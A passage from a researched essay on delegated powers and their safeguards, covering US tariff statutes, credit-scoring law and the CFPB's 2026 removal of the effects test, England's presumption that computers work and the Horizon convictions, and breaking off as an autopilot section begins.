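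Ending that tariff required no vote in Congress, so the President had nothing to veto. National emergencies also have a time limit, of one year, but the President can extend it by himself. The length of a time limit matters less than who can extend it.

The President still had other tariff powers after the surcharge ended. In his February dissent, Justice Kavanaugh had listed several other statutes and predicted that the ruling would not greatly restrict the President. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the President adjust imports that threaten national security, with no fixed maximum rate or end date. Section 301 of the 1974 Act covers unjustifiable foreign practices that burden American trade, and it also lacks the 150-day limit.

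A President who substitutes one of these statutes for Section 122 must first meet other conditions. Section 232 requires the Secretary of Commerce to investigate and report that the imports threaten national security. Section 301 requires an investigation by the U.S. Trade Representative and consultation with the foreign country. The resulting tariff can last longer, but the decision is slower and better documented. Whether these requirements protect importers depends on how seriously officials investigate and how closely courts examine their findings.

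### Which powers are hardest to take back

*Delegation Running Ratchet*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, sorts delegations by how hard they are for Congress to take back. The hardest are powers given to the President, or to officials he can dismiss at will, under laws with no feature that helps Congress recover them. The main example is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The Interior Secretary's power to make rules for public lands is nearly as hard to recover, since the President controls the Secretary and has much the same reason to veto a bill that would take the power back.

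The essay finds four features that reduce the difficulty. Independent commissioners made a presidential veto less likely, because the President gained less from a power he did not fully control. A legislative veto let a simple majority stop particular uses of a power. An automatic time limit returns the power to Congress without a vote, and dependence on annual funding lets Congress withhold money from a program it dislikes. *Chadha* removed legislative vetoes, and *Slaughter*, decided after the essay appeared, removed most of the protection for commissioners.

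In 1996 Congress tried to recover some control with the Congressional Review Act, which gives it a quick way to cancel new agency rules. The President can veto the cancellation, so the procedure works best against rules that he also opposes. In 2017, for example, Congress and the President cancelled a rule on arbitration clauses that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had issued under a director appointed by the previous President.

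*Delegation Running Ratchet* puts powers given to courts, states, private parties or Congress's own agencies at the other end of its scale. It argues that Congress has no problem taking these powers back, because none of the recipients can veto a bill. This is correct about procedure but too optimistic about politics, because a delegate with influential allies can block a law without any constitutional power to do so. American employers, for example, have no veto, yet bills to limit employment arbitration have repeatedly failed in the Senate.

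### Does Congress still have enough tools?

The usual reply to the retrieval problem is that Congress can act without repealing the delegation. A Lawfare article on the tariff case argues that Congress has "a variety of tools" even when the President threatens a veto. Gorsuch accepted part of this in *Learning Resources*, writing that Congress might use its control over spending to influence how the President exercises a power or to persuade him not to veto a bill.

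Congress can use spending to pressure agencies because most of them need new money every year. If Congress refuses to provide it, the President can't create the money with a veto. For the same reason, legislative vetoes partly survived *Chadha*. Congress kept requiring committee approval in spending laws, and agencies often complied because the same committees decided their budgets.

Congress's control over funding is much weaker for the powers at issue in the tariff case. *Delegation Running Ratchet* points out that tariffs raise money and that some agencies can support themselves partly by charging fees. Blocking assets or restricting trade also costs the government little compared with building a border wall. Congress could cut the budget of the officials who administer these measures, but that might also stop work it wants them to do.

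Congress's control over spending can also weaken. Bloomberg Government's *Tariff Decision Does Little to Check Trump’s Unilateral Actions* describes a systematic effort by the second Trump administration to reduce Congress's power over federal money, and presents it as a more serious challenge to the separation of powers than the tariffs. If a President can withhold money Congress has ordered him to spend, or move it to purposes Congress rejected, a threat from Congress to change his budget gives him less reason to compromise.

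## Credit scoring in the United States

Credit scoring replaced a private employee, the loan officer, with a formula. No law had reserved lending decisions to loan officers, but in the 1970s Congress gave applicants rights that apply whether a person or a formula decides. Applicants can see and dispute their credit records, learn why a lender refused them, and sue over discrimination. Most of these safeguards remain in force. The main exception is that in 2026 a federal agency removed from its regulations a test for neutral-looking rules that harm protected groups.

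### From the loan officer to the scorecard

For much of the twentieth century, a loan officer decided whether to lend after interviewing the applicant, checking references and perhaps calling the local credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's debts. In 1941 the economist David Durand showed that statistics on past loans could help separate good risks from bad. The engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac founded a company in 1956 to sell lenders formulas based on such statistics, and in 1989 it introduced the general-purpose FICO score, which became the industry standard.

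To build a scorecard, a statistician sorts several thousand past loans into those that borrowers repaid and those they did not. She finds which facts in the original applications best predicted repayment and assigns points to each. The lender adds up a new applicant's points and approves the application if the total reaches a cut-off.

A formula costs less than an interview and treats identical applications identically, but it cannot take into account an applicant's explanation that her late payments began with a hospital bill. It also hides mistaken refusals, because a lender soon learns which approved borrowers fail to repay but never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

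### The conditions of the 1970s

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 let people learn what a credit bureau had on file about them and dispute it. The bureau had to reinvestigate a disputed item and delete anything it could not verify. A lender that refused someone because of a credit report had to name the bureau that supplied it.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 prohibited lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Congress re-enacted it in 1976 and added race, color, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance to the prohibited grounds. It also required lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. The Senate committee hoped this requirement would discourage discrimination and teach applicants how to improve their chances.

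Age needed special treatment because it helps to predict repayment. The 1976 Act let lenders use age in an "empirically derived" scoring system if the system was "demonstrably and statistically sound". The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the detailed rules (Regulation B), added in 1977 that Congress had also intended an "effects test" for rules that were neutral on their face. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over responsibility for Regulation B in 2011.

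None of these conditions required a person to look at the application. An American lender may refuse someone based on a score alone. In contrast, the European Union's highest court ruled in 2023 that a score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

### One refused application

Suppose a woman applies for a credit card from a lender whose scorecard has five factors and a cut-off of 200 points. She scores 145. The figures below are invented.

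| Factor | Her points | Average of applicants who barely passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 55 | 62 | 7 | 88 | 33 |
| Balances compared with credit limits | 20 | 45 | 25 | 50 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 35 | 20 | 38 | 23 |
| Recent applications for credit | 25 | 28 | 3 | 30 | 5 |
| Types of credit used | 30 | 30 | 0 | 32 | 2 |
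| Total | 145 | 200 | 55 | 238 | 93 |

According to a legal summary on Mondaq, a lender can't just tell a rejected applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score. It has to give her the principal reasons or tell her that she may ask for them. The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. The lender can compare her points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the cut-off, or with the average for all applicants.

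The choice of method can change the reasons an applicant is given. If the lender gives two reasons, the notice would list her balances and the length of her credit history under the first method, or her payment record and her balances under the second. Both notices would be lawful. According to the commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, but it doesn't set a required number.

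She also learns which credit bureau supplied her report. If the lender relied on a credit bureau's score, a 2010 law entitles her to see that score and the range of possible scores.

But she doesn't learn the cut-off, the points she lost on each factor or how much she would have to change. Suppose the notice lists her balances and the length of her history, and she brings both up to the average for people who barely passed. She gains 45 points, reaches 190, and the lender refuses her again. The lender may also write "length of credit history" without saying that hers is too short.

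The notice is more useful for finding factual mistakes. If she has no large balances, she can see from the first reason that something is wrong with her record, much as the fictitious citations revealed a problem with the Quebec arbitrator's award.

### Reasons from complex models

A traditional scorecard adds up separate points for each factor, so it is easy to see how much each one lowered an applicant's score. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the others. Suppose a model subtracts 60 points from anyone who has both high balances and a short credit history, but nothing from someone with only one of these problems. An applicant with both would regain all 60 points if she lowered her balances or if she had a longer history. If the lender attributed a 60-point loss to each factor, the losses would add up to 120 points, twice the actual loss.

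One common solution, the Shapley value, divides the loss evenly here and assigns 30 points to each factor. Suppose that her recent applications for credit lowered her score by another 40 points by themselves. They would be listed first on her notice, even though she would gain more by paying down her balances. The calculation is sound, but it measures each factor's share of the result and doesn't identify the change that would help her most.

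In 2022, researchers at Stanford and the research organization FinRegLab tested software tools that explain lending models. They found that some could identify the factors behind refusals, but none was best for every purpose.

The CFPB addressed complex models in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that a lender must give specific reasons even if its algorithm is too complicated for the lender to understand. The second circular, released in September 2023 and published by the CFPB (2024) in the Federal Register, said that a lender using AI could not rely on the checklist of reasons on the agency's sample forms if none of them was the real one. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

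The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. It appears to have withdrawn the 2023 circular too. *Federal Regulatory Developments*, a summary by the law firm WBK, lists "multiple" items on AI-based credit refusals among the withdrawals, and the CFPB had issued only two circulars on the subject.

The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC 2025) points out that the withdrawals did not change any statute, regulation or official interpretation. Regulation B already forbids lenders from ticking the closest reason on the sample form when the real reason is something else, so their legal duty is much the same as before. Enforcement is less likely, however, because the CFPB announced that it would not prioritize action against companies that departed from the withdrawn guidance.

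Applicants can still sue, and the Dodd-Frank Act extended the time limit for doing so from two years to five (CFPB, *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)*, 2011). But a misleading notice is hard for them to recognize because they cannot see the model.

Regulators could check for such problems by comparing the reasons that many lenders give for refusing credit. The CFPB had planned to collect these reasons from lenders to small businesses, but dropped the requirement on May 1, 2026. In *12 CFR Part 1002*, the CFPB says the change avoids unnecessary costs that might reduce lending.

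### Disputes about the data

Congress has expanded the right to dispute a credit record since 1970. In 1996 it also required the companies that supply the data, such as banks and debt collectors, to investigate disputes, and in 2003 it gave everyone a free annual report from each of the three national credit bureaus. But the way the bureaus handle disputes has often made the right less useful.

A typical dispute begins with a letter or an online form. The credit bureau reduces the complaint to a short code, such as one for an account that is not the consumer's, and sends the code electronically to the company that supplied the data. That company checks its own records and replies. If it confirms the item, the bureau usually leaves it in the report.

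Investigating a disputed debt can amount to checking the same database a second time. In *Johnson v. MBNA* (2004), a woman disputed a credit card debt of about $17,000 that she said belonged to her former husband. The bank's employees compared her details with those in its computer system but didn't look for the original application. A federal appeals court held that the law required a reasonable investigation and upheld the jury's award of about $90,000 to her. In an earlier case against the credit bureau TransUnion, there was evidence that its clerks had to handle ten disputes an hour.

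In December 2012 the CFPB reported that the three bureaus passed about 85 percent of disputes on to the companies that supplied the data, generally without the documents consumers had sent. The bureaus later added a way to forward them. In a 2015 settlement with New York's attorney general, they also agreed to have trained employees review documents when a supplier rejected a dispute.

The best independent evidence of error comes from a study that the FTC sent to Congress in December 2012. Researchers helped 1,001 people go through their credit reports from all three bureaus:

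- 26 percent found at least one error that might affect their credit.
- 21 percent disputed an item and had a report changed.
- 13 percent saw their credit score change as a result.
- About 5 percent moved into a better risk category, which might get them a cheaper car loan.

Most of the errors were not costly, but 5 percent of American adults with credit records is around ten million people. About four in five of those who filed disputes got some change, which suggests the process was more than a formality. However, these people had expert help in finding errors, which most consumers don't have. The FTC also contacted 121 participants whose disputes had left some items unchanged. Nearly 70 percent still believed at least some of the disputed information was wrong.

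Complaints to the CFPB suggest that results got worse later. In 2019 the three bureaus reported giving some relief in nearly 25 percent of the complaints the agency analyzed, but by 2021 the figure was under 2 percent. The bureaus blamed credit-repair companies for sending large numbers of complaints on consumers' behalf. These complaints could explain some of the fall, but the bureaus could also use them as an excuse to reject genuine ones.

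In January 2025 the CFPB ordered Equifax, one of the three bureaus, to pay a $15 million penalty for failings that included ignoring consumers' evidence. Four months later the agency withdrew several pieces of guidance on investigating disputes, along with its circulars on AI. Like the duty to send reasons notices, the duty to investigate remains in the statute, but its enforcement depends more on private lawsuits when the regulator does less.

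Even a perfect dispute process would correct only the data. The woman in the example can challenge a false balance, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act gives her no right to argue that the lender's formula puts too much weight on balances.

### The standard for systems that use age

A lender that includes age in a scorecard must develop and validate the scorecard by accepted statistical methods, and it can't give an older applicant negative points for her age. It must also keep checking that the scorecard works, for example by comparing the share of late payers at each score level. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) kept these requirements.

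Unlike most of the other safeguards in this history, the standard requires someone to collect evidence of the delegate's performance. But the official interpretations set no timetable for new checks, and applicants don't see the results. Under Regulation B, the standard is only a condition for using age, so a lender that leaves age out doesn't have to meet it. A scorecard can also pass by predicting defaults accurately overall, even if lenders using it refuse one group much more often than another, a problem left to the effects test.

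### How the effects test worked

The test came from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court held that an employer's neutral hiring requirements could be unlawful if they excluded many more black applicants and were not adequately related to the job. Lawyers call this disparate impact, as distinct from disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a protected characteristic.

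Regulation B's official interpretations applied the idea to credit in stages. An applicant or regulator first had to show that a lender's practice disproportionately harmed a protected group. The lender could then defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need. The practice could still be unlawful if another method would meet that need equally well and do less harm. For example, a minimum income for an overdraft might exclude more women than men, but it would probably be lawful if the lender could show that income was related to repayment.

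The last stage was especially important for scoring formulas. If a lender had two models that predicted defaults equally well, choosing the one that refused far more black applicants could be illegal under the old rule, even if nobody at the company meant any harm.

The CFPB's rule of April 22, 2026, in force since July 21, deleted the effects test from Regulation B and added a sentence saying that ECOA does not provide for it. A neutral factor is now unlawful under the regulation only if it stands in for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people. The agency also removed a warning that neutral factors in scoring systems could be challenged, but kept the statement that such systems generally treat all applicants objectively.

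Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports that the agency will stop using statistical analyses of disparate impact under the Act. The change matters more for formulas than for loan officers. Investigators can sometimes prove a loan officer's prejudice from what he said or wrote. Because a formula has no motives, they would have to prove the intentions of the people who built or chose it, and those people may not know why it produces a racial gap.

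### Two readings of the statute

ECOA forbids a lender to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race or another protected characteristic. The CFPB reads these words as covering only intentional discrimination. It contrasts them with the employment and housing laws under which the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims. Those laws contain phrases about results that ECOA lacks, such as "otherwise adversely affect" and "otherwise make unavailable".

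The National Association of Consumer Advocates' *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) replies that "on the basis of" itself refers to effects. The Supreme Court had used the phrase in *Griggs* three years before Congress passed ECOA. This argument is weak by itself. In ordinary English, refusing someone on the basis of her race means refusing her because of it, and the CFPB points out that *Griggs* seems to use the two expressions interchangeably.

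Consumer groups have a better argument based on the Fair Housing Act. Its section on home loans forbids lenders to "discriminate against any person" because of race and, like ECOA, doesn't mention effects. But in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the section allows disparate-impact claims. The CFPB answers that the Court gave little explanation and that the context was different. The same section exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race, an exemption that would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination. ECOA's exemptions, by contrast, concern lenders who openly ask about or use a protected characteristic, such as age.

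The two sides also disagree about a clause on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how far a lender's violation was intentional. Consumer groups infer that some violations must be unintentional. The CFPB thinks the clause may refer to different degrees of intention. The clause is weak evidence for either side, because a lender can also break the Act by accidentally failing to send a notice.

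The legislative history clearly favors the consumer groups. The Senate report on the 1976 Act said that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and cited *Griggs* as a guide. Supporters of the new rule objected that the report came two years after Congress had chosen the words "discriminate" and "on the basis of", but Congress re-enacted the whole statute in 1976 and so adopted those words again with the report in front of it. The CFPB's better answer is that Congress votes on a statute, not on a committee's explanation of it.

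Judges have rarely examined closely whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does, though the Supreme Court later vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more appeals courts have assumed that it does without deciding.

Both sides also rely on *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision that ended *Chevron* deference. The CFPB cites it for the principle that a statute has a single best meaning. But judges no longer have to accept the CFPB's view of that meaning. They may still give weight to early and consistent interpretations, which favors the Federal Reserve's 1977 reading over the CFPB's 2026 reading. Even so, the CFPB has a good chance of winning because the Supreme Court emphasizes statutory text.

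The CFPB also argued that the effects test might lead lenders to avoid useful new models, or to adjust their policies by race to escape liability, which could violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Opponents answered that the CFPB's proposal had given no examples of lenders doing this, and that one person's loan doesn't usually prevent another's. The business-need defense also meant that lenders never had to produce equal approval rates. The CFPB treated the statute's wording as decisive, writing that "policy cannot override the law". It did not argue that scoring had proved fair enough to make the test unnecessary.

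The duty to give reasons and the right to dispute may have lasted longer partly because Congress wrote them into the statutes. The effects test appeared only in a regulation and in committee reports, so an agency could delete it without asking Congress. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal to do so, most of them opposed, and adopted the proposal without substantial change.

### Did scoring widen access and reduce bias?

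The Federal Reserve Board examined this question in a 2007 report that Congress ordered. Its staff matched about 300,000 anonymous credit records with Social Security data on race, sex and age, which lenders are mostly forbidden to collect.

Scores predicted repayment within every group the staff studied, but average scores differed widely. On a scale from 0 to 100 that ranked people by score, the average was about 54 for white people, 38 for Hispanic people and 26 for black people. The staff then rebuilt the scoring model in ways that removed any advantage from guessing a person's race. The results barely changed, so the factors did not seem to be standing in for race. Black borrowers also defaulted somewhat more often than their scores predicted, whereas one would expect them to default less often than predicted if the scores had underrated them.

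The study did find smaller distortions. Some factors partly stood in for age and slightly lowered older people's scores. Recent immigrants also had lower scores than their later repayment justified, because their short credit histories resembled those of young people.

The Board concluded that scoring had probably made credit cheaper and more widely available, including to minorities. This is plausible, since a cheap and reliable estimate of risk lets lenders lend to people they have never met. But the Board could not fully separate the effects of scoring from those of other changes in lending over the same years. It based its view that scoring reduced discrimination largely on the argument that a formula leaves less room for a loan officer's prejudice.

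These findings are good evidence that traditional scores were accurate, and they rebut the simplest charge of bias. They don't show that the effects test was unnecessary, because lenders had by then worked under it for thirty years. They also provide little evidence about newer models that use other kinds of data. Nor do scores remove every difference in treatment. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that lenders still refused mortgages to applicants of color more often in 2023, regardless of credit score and income. That claim comes from an organization involved in suing the CFPB, and lenders also consider facts that such comparisons may leave out.

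### Lawsuits and state laws

The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington in May 2026 to overturn the new rule. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the alliance argues that the rule conflicts with ECOA, that the CFPB allowed only 32 days for comments and answered them inadequately, and that the agency's acting director lacked authority. The alliance didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so it took effect in July. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second lawsuit in federal court in Boston on October 29. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the legal battle as "ongoing" that day.

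Even if both lawsuits fail, the effects test will still apply to mortgages and other loans secured by a home, because the Fair Housing Act covers them. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on disparate impact, but it can't overrule the Supreme Court's 2015 decision.

For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, much depends on the state. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that a disparate impact may still be illegal there, and Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026. National lenders may therefore keep testing their models for disparate impact, because using a different model in each state would be awkward.

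In September 2026 the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down one of the state safeguards, New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule. The lenders argue that they could comply only by making race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

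## Computer records as proof in English courts

Unlike a credit score, which can decide a loan application by itself, a computer record in a criminal trial only supplies a fact, and the jury or magistrates still decide whether the defendant is guilty. Sometimes, though, that fact is nearly the whole case. Suppose a computer record shows that £20,000 is missing from a post office. As Green explains in *Computer says guilty* (2023), an English court can accept the record as proof of a real shortfall unless the defendant shows that the computer was at fault. The court then leaves the question of whether any money was lost to the computer.

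In 1984 Parliament required anyone relying on a computer record as evidence to show that the computer had been working properly. It repealed the requirement in 1999. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran post offices, in cases that used data from faulty accounting software. The Post Office's failure to hand over evidence was probably a bigger cause of these convictions than the repeal, which many campaigners blame.

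### Section 69 in practice

Section 69 of the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984* barred a computer-produced document from evidence unless the side using it could show that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. That side also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at the time, or that any fault did not affect the document's accuracy.

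Prosecutors could usually meet this condition with a certificate signed by someone responsible for the computer, who vouched for it to the best of his knowledge and belief. They could also call a witness, who did not have to be a specialist. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a store detective testified that the shop's till rolls showed no sale of the goods found with the defendant, and that the central computer had given no trouble. The House of Lords held that this was enough. Lord Griffiths thought it would very rarely be necessary to call an expert.

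The condition did occasionally stop a prosecution. In *R v Cochrane*, the Court of Appeal quashed a conviction for stealing money from a cash machine because no witness could testify that the building society's central computer was working properly. Harmless faults did not make a record inadmissible. In 1997 the House of Lords accepted a reading from a breath-testing machine whose clock was more than an hour wrong, because the clock played no part in measuring alcohol.

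### The case for repeal

The Law Commission recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal section 69 without replacing it. It thought the section missed the main causes of inaccuracy, because most computer errors were either obvious at once or came from someone entering the wrong data. Computers were also becoming too complex to examine and certify in full. A person who received a printout from another organization might be unable to prove how that organization's computer worked. Finally, the section was inconsistent, because it applied to a printout used as evidence but not to the same printout if an expert relied on it to form an opinion.

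The Commission concluded that section 69 "serves no useful purpose", according to the Law Gazette. It and "the vast majority" of the people it had consulted believed it would be fair to presume that a computer was working properly.

A certificate from a manager who knew little about the software was indeed weak protection, and other people's printouts were a real problem. But the claim that errors were obvious was unsafe, because an accounting program can record a payment twice without anything looking wrong on the screen. The argument from complexity also counts against the presumption, because it is hard to justify presuming that a system works when nobody can fully examine it.

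The Commission may have misread the expert opinions on computer errors that it relied on. Christie, in *The Law Commission and section 69*, reports that two of the three main experts the Commission cited have confirmed that it misrepresented their work. Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the convicted subpostmasters for more than 15 years, told the House of Lords that repeal came partly at the request of the Post Office, which wanted to make prosecutions easier. The other arguments for repeal might well have persuaded Parliament anyway.

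Section 60 of the *Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999* abolished the requirement, with effect from 2000.

### The presumption that computers work

After the repeal, judges applied an older rule to computers, one they had used for devices such as speedometers and traffic lights. Under this rule, courts presume, without evidence to the contrary, that "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time" (de Silva, 2024, *Law relating to computer generated evidence*).

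Evidence can rebut the presumption. Under the official notes to the 1999 Act, if there is evidence that the computer may not have been working, the side relying on its records must prove that it was. In principle, then, a defendant only has to raise a real doubt about the computer, and the prosecution must still prove guilt.

Defendants have difficulty finding evidence to raise the doubt. Anyone at a junction can see that a traffic light is stuck, but a fault in accounting software may be visible only in error logs and transaction data, which the accuser or its supplier holds. A court is unlikely to treat a defendant's bare statement that the computer must be wrong as evidence of a fault, and without such evidence she may struggle to persuade a judge that she needs the logs. IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), written at the Ministry of Justice's request,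 found that judges often refuse to order disclosure when computer evidence is in dispute.

### The Horizon prosecutions

Horizon was an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, regularly counted their cash and stock and compared the total with the figure Horizon had calculated. The Post Office expected them to repay any shortfall. A subpostmaster who couldn't explain a shortfall might sign accounts stating that the cash was there so that she could open the next day, which exposed her to a charge of false accounting. The Post Office investigated and prosecuted many of these cases itself.

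A fault at Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015 shows how a shortfall could arise without any theft. The branch received £8,000 in cash, but Horizon recorded the delivery four times, so the accounts showed £24,000 more than the branch had received.

In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, a subpostmistress in Surrey, of stealing more than £74,000. She had argued that Horizon was at fault, and her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more of its data. The judge sent her to prison on her son's tenth birthday, when she was eight weeks pregnant. *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, in the Solicitors Journal, points out that subpostmasters had neither the computing knowledge nor the forensic accounting skills to find faults themselves.

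About 550 subpostmasters eventually sued the Post Office together, which let them share the cost of lawyers and experts. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that its faults had caused false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could alter a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, and dismissed three appeals.

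Hundreds of other people had not appealed. Parliament cleared most of them through the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which quashed all convictions that met its conditions when it became law on May 24. The Act covers offences allegedly committed from September 1996, when pilot testing of Horizon began.

### Did the repeal cause the convictions?

Mayer Brown (2025) reports 90 convictions in the 11 years before 1999 and more than 900 from 1999 to 2015, a rise from about eight a year to more than fifty. The timing seems to support the campaigners, but Horizon spread to branches across the country at almost the same time as the repeal took effect, so the totals don't show how much of the rise came from the change in the law and how much from the software. Mayer Brown adds that most of the 90 convictions came after Horizon's first use in 1996, while section 69 was still in force.

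Section 69 did not stop every such prosecution. In a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Committee (2nd Day)* (2026), Lord Beamish, another longtime campaigner, described a Northumberland postmistress whom the Post Office prosecuted in 1998. In February 2026, she received the letter overturning her conviction. Other convictions from the 1990s involved Capture, an earlier program that branches ran from floppy disks. Beamish thought there were fewer than 30 of these cases. Flinders reports in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026) that the Post Office has opposed the first to reach the Court of Appeal, although an influential group told it there was a "clear case" that the Capture convictions were unsafe.

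There is also little sign that prosecutors relied openly on the presumption. The Post Office Scandal website's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* states that, to its writer's knowledge, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. It could still have influenced what lawyers and judges assumed. But many subpostmasters pleaded guilty, often to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a theft charge, so no jury weighed the computer evidence in their cases.

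In its 2021 judgment, the Court of Appeal concentrated on the Post Office's conduct. It found that the Post Office had treated each shortfall as a proven loss and left defendants to disprove it, while withholding the material they needed to do so. In 2013 a barrister had warned the Post Office that its main expert witness, a Fujitsu engineer, had not told courts about faults he knew of. The appellants' lawyers did not see that advice until 2020.

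Fujitsu's own statements suggest that section 69 would not have exposed these faults. Fraser found that Fujitsu staff used a standard form of words when they gave evidence about Horizon's records, including in Misra's case. Years after section 69 was repealed, the wording still followed it closely and affirmed that the system had been operating properly. Fujitsu would presumably have signed certificates under section 69 just as readily.

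Even so, the repeal probably did some harm. If section 69 had still applied, Misra's lawyers could have asked the judge to exclude the Horizon records until the prosecution proved that the system worked. They would also have had a stronger argument for seeing the error logs. Whether that would have helped depends on what the Post Office would then have disclosed. Baroness Kidron gave the Lords an example in which the truth did emerge under the presumption. Prosecutors had accused nurses at the Princess of Wales Hospital in Wales of falsifying patient records, and the trial collapsed when it emerged that a visiting engineer had removed the missing data.

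### The government's review since 2025

In May 2022 the government had "no plans to review the presumption", according to an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Admissibility of Evidence* (2022). It changed its position after the Horizon scandal became a national issue. From January 21 to April 15, 2025, the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for evidence on whether the presumption was still suitable and what might replace it.

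Ten months after the deadline, the justice minister Baroness Levitt told the Lords that the government was still considering the replies. She accepted that the presumption could create "an enormous obstacle for defendants". Campaigners tried to change the presumption through the Victims and Courts Bill, but withdrew one amendment in February 2026 and a narrower one in March. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Arbuthnot had left a meeting with Levitt believing that she wanted to use the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases.

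The bill became law on April 29, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026). It included neither amendment, and the presumption remains in place. The ministry had promised to publish a summary of the replies to its call for evidence, but its page still showed no summary in September 2026.

### What might replace it

The February amendment would simply have restored section 69. Levitt objected that the section would now cover text messages, doctors' records, driver-licensing printouts and criminal records from the police computer, and that proving each system reliable could bring the courts to a standstill. Earlier ministers had made a similar objection. Kidron had answered them in the same debate, before Levitt spoke, by arguing that if computer evidence is so widespread, the law cannot leave it untested. This is a good reason to have some test, but it doesn't answer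 the objection to testing everything. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, consider both section 69 and the presumption outdated, because police and prosecutors now also use AI systems whose outputs are only probabilities.

The March amendment partly met Levitt's concern. It would have abolished the presumption but admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Courts would have admitted most text messages and medical records without argument. The second condition is the weak one, since a judge in 2010 might have decided that Misra had no reasonable basis for a challenge precisely because she had not seen the error logs. The amendment relied on rules of court to give defendants a fair opportunity to challenge the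 evidence, so its protection would have depended heavily on what those rules let them see.

The ministry would rather limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud-detection program. It would exclude what a device merely records, including photographs, messages and breathalyser readings. This would save the courts much work, but the distinction is hard to justify. A breathalyser calculates its result from a sensor's signal, and a fault in that calculation could lead to an innocent driver being convicted. Levitt also saw a stronger case for reform where a conviction rests solely or mainly on computer evidence. That test would cover many Horizon cases, but not a trial in which a false record was one of several important pieces of evidence.

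New procedural rules would be quicker than an Act. Lord Thomas, a former Lord Chief Justice, noted that civil courts had responded quickly with a practice direction when lawyers began citing cases that AI had invented. Kidron called the government's plan a "quick fix" and asked how defendants would get access to the system behind the evidence. Criminal rules would also not cover civil cases, such as the Post Office's claim against the subpostmaster Lee Castleton over a shortfall of about £25,000. He lost, and the costs bankrupted him.

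The Law Society, which represents solicitors, proposed that organizations show their systems are reliable through regular review, independent assurance and disclosure of the technical standards they follow. It also wanted AI systems to have an additional certificate. Arbuthnot quoted a letter from Levitt saying that German courts require systems to meet formal test protocols and that India has a strict statutory process for authenticating evidence. He pointed out that neither country's criminal courts had "ground to a halt". PROBabLE Futures, the research project behind the submission by Lawal and colleagues, proposed setting three levels of scrutiny for different types of system and putting more of the burden on the side using the evidence. Courts would then have to agree on which level applied, perhaps with experts on both sides.

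A certificate also covers only the version that someone tested, and suppliers keep changing their software. A defendant accused over a shortfall in March needs to see the supplier's error log for that month to know what was wrong with the system then.

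## Autopilots in airliners

Aviation regulators require a manufacturer to show that an autopilot works before an airline can use it, whereas English courts presume that a computer is working. Regulators also set a minimum crew and require a pilot who stays responsible for the flight, keeps a lookout and is ready to take over. All these conditions remain in force after decades of routine use, so the autopilot is the best candidate for a case of delegation in which the safeguards held. But pilots have lost some of the skills they need to take over, and the certification system failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX.

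### What an autopilot decides

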